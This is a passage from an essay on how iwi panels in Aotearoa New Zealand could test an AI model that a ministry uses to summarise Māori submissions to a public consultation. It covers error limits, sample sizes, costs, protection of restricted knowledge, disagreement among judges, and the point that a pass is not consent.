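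Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawaiʻi, half of whom had encountered biased output when using AI for teaching. The teachers designed tools for checking AI answers. One group wanted to trace who had taught the author of a source, because a proverb can have several valid readings and their trust in a reading depends on its lineage. The teachers wanted to decide whether to use a particular lesson plan, or an AI system at all, and few wanted to help AI companies improve their products. An iwi would face a similar decision about a ministry's model.

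### An illustrative test for one consultation

The design below is an illustration, and nobody has run it. Its numbers are guesses that a real panel would change, except for the counts of submissions.

Suppose a ministry is about to consult on who may take water from rivers. It expects the same response as the Regulatory Standards Bill, which drew 22,821 submissions, including 114 from iwi and hapū. Before the consultation opens, iwi with interests in the rivers appoint a panel of six, which the ministry pays. The panel includes fluent readers of te reo Māori, someone who knows Treaty law and people who have written submissions. It starts by defining which errors matter.

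| Error | Example | Most errors allowed in 60 test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Position lost | An iwi backs a cap on water use but rejects the Crown's power to allocate, and the model labels it "support" | 3 |
| Authority misdescribed | "We never gave up authority over this river" becomes "the submitter would like more say" | 3 |
| Knowledge exposed | A summary repeats the location of a spring that the sender asked officials to restrict | 0 |
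| Mistranslation | A passage about burying a placenta (*whenua*) becomes a passage about land | 3 |

The panel then assembles 60 texts. Some are old submissions whose senders agree to the use, and the panel writes the rest, with invented springs and families. A few are hapū submissions in which the chair writes in the first person, to test whether the software recognises them as collective. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, supports writing the texts this way. It warns against machine-translated test material and recommends text written by native speakers, vetted by the community and checked for leaks into training data.

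Before anyone sees the model's output, two panel members separately write down what a correct reading of each text would contain. The ministry receives the texts without those answers, processes them with the model, instructions and theme list it plans to use in the consultation, and returns the output to the panel for scoring.

If the model exceeds any of the limits, people read the collective submissions without it, and the ministry doesn't publish the model's labels for them. If the model passes, the panel can still require people to read particular submissions, such as those with long passages in te reo.

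A model could pass the knowledge exposure test and still expose restricted knowledge in real submissions. If it made this mistake in one text out of 20, it would have about a 5% chance of passing a 60-text test without a mistake (0.95^60 = 0.046), but would expose something in about six of the 114 real submissions. So the ministry should keep restricted passages away from the model even after a perfect score.

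### How many real submissions people should read

Once the consultation closes, officials need to know how the model performed on the submissions they received. A random check of 500 would include, on average, only about 2.5 from iwi or hapū (500 × 114 / 22,821), and about one such check in 12 would include none.

Officials could instead sample from the 114 directly. To estimate an error rate to within five points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, they would need about 384 submissions from a very large group (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05²). This assumes that the true error rate is 50%, which is the hardest rate to pin down and the safe assumption when nobody knows the answer. Because there are only 114 submissions, they need fewer:

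384 / (1 + 383/114) ≈ 88

Reading all 114 submissions is simpler than sampling 88. The other 26 would take 52 hours at two hours each, and reading them would eliminate sampling error and give every iwi and hapū a human reader. If officials assumed an error rate of 10%, the sample would fall to about 63, but they could justify that assumption only if they already had a good idea of the result.

Testing the model is useful even if people read every collective submission. The model's totals can reach a minister before staff have finished reading, as happened at the Ministry for Regulation. Thousands of Māori may also write as individuals, some of them in te reo or about a place that only their family knows. Nobody will read these submissions in full, and the panel's test gives some idea of how the model would handle them. Officials can also learn from the test whether the software can find the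 collective submissions that people are meant to read.

### Who does the work

The main practical objection is that Māori experts, who are already short of time, would be doing quality control for the government. Zhao and colleagues warn against letting the burden of checking AI fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Ministries have little capacity to share that burden. Of the 39 public bodies Taiuru asked, 28 had no staff assigned to Māori data.

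The illustrative test would take roughly 190 hours. Two judges, each spending half an hour per text, would need 60 hours to write correct readings of 60 texts. Scoring the output would take another 30 hours, and two days of meetings for six people would add 96. Reading all 114 real submissions, at two hours each, would take 228 hours, so the test nearly doubles the work for a single consultation of this size. It makes sense if several ministries share a panel and its material, or if the panel's findings will apply to many thousands of individual submissions. Otherwise, an iwi could reasonably tell the ministry to spend the money on readers.

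Paying experts would address the complaint about unpaid labour, but it wouldn't create more of them. The Inuit partners and researchers behind IKTRACE worked on their nine categories from a workshop in January 2024 until December 2025. Work on four kinds of error should take much less time, though a panel representing many iwi might also need months. Ministries would have to fund a standing panel instead of convening one for each consultation.

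A cheaper option is to have a second AI model do the judging, but its scores may not match those of native speakers. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, AI judges scored the language of texts from a small, old model slightly above that of a newer one, by 2.66 to 2.56 out of 5. Three native speakers rated the newer model much higher, by 3.82 to 2.33. The samples were small, with 23 texts from one model and 11 from the other, and the judges rated fluency, not the accuracy of a summary. Current models are also far better at te reo than most models are at Bashkir. But a panel would still have to compare an AI judge with its own members before using it, so some human work would remain.

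### Keeping the test from exposing knowledge

Losing control of a collection of texts that shows which springs are sacred, and explains why, would be worse than losing control of any single submission. People have reason to worry about this. The First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia (FPCC, 2026) objects that Meta built speech tools for four Indigenous languages in Canada with recordings it had scraped from another organisation's collection, apparently against that organisation's terms. Teachers in Hawaiʻi told Zhao and colleagues that they were afraid to put their Hawaiian-language teaching resources online, where hostile people might misuse them.

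Testing with invented details avoids most of the danger. A summary that repeats the location of an invented spring still fails the test, but nobody can use it to find and desecrate a real one. This approach would also respect the rule in Taiuru's presentation against putting tapu knowledge, including whakapapa, into generative AI. The panel's test would be somewhat less realistic, because invented testimony may be tidier than an elder's real account.

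The panel can hold the correct readings on its own computers, as Te Hiku Media did with its speech data. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that Māori speakers both made and annotated the recordings, so the labels stayed in Māori hands too. The test texts are harder to protect because a supplier's model has to receive them to process them. The KĀʿEO team limited this risk by using a closed workspace that deleted its sessions, and by giving Claude no direct access to the secret exam questions. A ministry could also run a downloadable model on a computer that the panel controls, but the result would apply only to that model.

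Secrecy means the ministry has to accept a failing score without seeing the answers. The panel should show officials a few failures in full so they can improve their instructions, and then replace those texts. An independent reviewer whom both sides trust could see the rest.

### When the judges disagree

Māori judges won't all read a submission the same way. In the Hawaiian workshops, most teachers found an AI-written maths puzzle about pineapple picking offensive because of plantations' part in Hawaiʻi's colonisation, but some saw no bias. The teachers also disagreed about who should run a checking system. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

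Zhao and colleagues suggest recording the judges' reasons, giving more weight to people with closer knowledge of the culture, and starting newcomers on simpler tasks. If two judges disagree about whether a summary of a submission lost an iwi's position, they can ask the iwi. For restricted knowledge, the cautious rule is to count an exposure if either judge sees one. For the remaining disputes, the panel could report a range, such as two to five errors if both judges found two and at least one judge found five. If the range includes scores on both sides of the pass mark, people should read the submissions.

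Judges appointed by iwi would gain little by failing a good model, since failure only means that people read the submissions. Officials may still suspect them of doing so to win an argument with the Crown. Writing down the correct readings before seeing the model's output makes it harder for the judges to change the standard afterwards.

### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies only to the model version and instructions tested, and either may change during a consultation. One new rule in the prompt, like those the Ministry for Regulation seems to have added, could change how the model labels every submission that criticises part of a bill.

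The ministry's contract could require the supplier to keep the tested version available until the consultation ends. If the supplier refuses, or the ministry edits its instructions or theme list, the earlier pass no longer counts and the panel runs the test again. Repeating the test takes less work because the texts and correct readings already exist, though someone still has to score the new output. The panel should hold back some unused texts for repeat tests, in case officials have tuned their instructions to the old ones. RNZ reported that Te Kāhui Raraunga's AI framework also calls for regular monitoring for bias. If the only available model fails halfway through a consultation, officials must have people ready to read the submissions instead.

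### A pass is not consent

The hardest objection to fix through better test design is that a ministry would treat a pass as permission. An iwi could help write the test, see the model pass, and later read in a Cabinet paper that Māori had approved the use of AI on submissions. This gives some iwi a strong reason not to take part, especially those that object to sending their texts to a foreign company, however accurate its model is.

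Accuracy and consent are separate questions. Under Māori algorithmic sovereignty, the requirement for free, prior and informed consent applies to any algorithm used on a Māori community, even one that shows no bias. Zhao and colleagues observe that most AI audits assume the system will be used once it is fixed, although refusing to use it may be the best course. A panel should therefore settle the terms of its test in writing before it starts. A pass would cover one consultation and one version of the set-up. It would not apply to iwi that took no part, and those that did could still ask for a person to read their submissions.

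Paying for the test would give a ministry a measured error rate on texts that its own checks barely touch, which would help it defend its summary if someone challenged it in court or before the Waitangi Tribunal. Officials could still fairly answer that they have little reason to pay for a test that an iwi can ignore when the model passes. If a ministry decides the error rate isn't worth 190 hours of the panel's time, it can have people read the 114 submissions and keep the texts out of the model altogether.
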